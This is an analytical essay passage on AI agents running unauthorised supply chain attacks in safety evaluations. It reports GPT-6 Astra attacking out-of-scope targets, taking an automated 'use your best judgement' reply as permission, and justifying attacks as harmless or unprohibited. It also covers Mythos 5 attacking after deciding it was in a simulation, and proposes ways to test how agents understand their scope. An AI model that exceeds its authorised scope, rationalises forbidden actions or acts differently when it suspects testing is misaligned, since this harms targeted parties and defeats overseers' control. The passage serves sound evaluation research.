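According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The institute running the tests then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Ambiguous wording may explain many of Astra's attacks, but it cannot explain all of them.

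Astra was also the only one of the three models to ask for permission, which it often did before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A cautious agent should ask about a fringe case, but asking is no safeguard if the agent treats any reply as approval. The test's design may be partly to blame, because "use your best judgement" leaves the decision to the agent.

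According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra's stated justifications were that an attack was harmless or that nothing prohibited it. Both could be excuses, or they could equally reflect a mistaken concept of permission. A harmless action can still be unauthorised, and an instruction that lists what is in scope rules out everything else.

Agents that stay inside a boundary are just as hard to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) used simulations to follow up on the July incident and sorted the reasons models gave for not completing an attack. Some wrote that the attack would be out of scope or harmful, and others cited practical barriers. A model that stops only because it is blocked has not shown that it shares the boundary. The transcripts often mixed these reasons, and the paper treats its counts as indicative only.

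The main limitation of the Astra results, according to the institute, is that the model may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation. This could have raised or lowered the rate, since a model may be more careful if it concludes that it is being tested, but may attack more freely if it concludes that nobody involved is real, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's test.

OpenAI assessed Astra much more favourably, describing it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It cited a new set of tests and a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Both findings could be true, because a model may exceed its scope less often in everyday work but more often in situations modelled on past failures, much as KataGo was superhuman in ordinary games and still lost to rings. The institute's figure is probably the better warning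 about an agent under pressure to reach a target, but it does not estimate how often Astra would misbehave in normal use.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model could fail in this way because it misjudges its limits or because it ignores them. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Those safeguards restrict what the model will help users do, so they are not evidence that it better understands where a task ends.

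### Asking the agent where its task ends

Like the office tasks of Zhang and colleagues, these tests record only what agents do, which cannot separate the two explanations. Suppose two pharmacy agents each take ward medicine in 19 of 100 runs. Before each run, engineers ask the agent which of the hospital's consignments it may touch. One agent lists the ward trolleys as permitted in exactly the 19 runs in which it later takes from them. The other always lists them as off limits and takes from them anyway. The first agent needs a better concept of the pharmacy, but teaching the second where the pharmacy ends would not change its behavior.

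Asking an agent to list its limits may make it more likely to respect them, which would affect the result. Engineers could ask a separate copy instead, but the copy might state different limits from those the original agent acts on, just as models in the grid puzzles often changed their stated rules between attempts. An agent could also have learned to state the correct boundary while using a different one to plan.

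The reasoning an agent writes while it works has a similar weakness. It may record what led to an action, or it may justify a choice the agent would have made anyway. When Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation, the date may have convinced it, or the model may have been looking for a reason to continue.

Changing one fact at a time gives stronger evidence than either kind of statement. The agent had probably misjudged the boundary if attacks stop when the instructions spell it out, and probably had not if they continue at the same rate. Anthropic thinks its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope. It could test this by rerunning the exercises in a sealed environment with only that change. It could also test for mistaken beliefs by varying how real the simulated companies look.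 An agent whose only problem was a false belief should attack less as the evidence that a company is real gets stronger.
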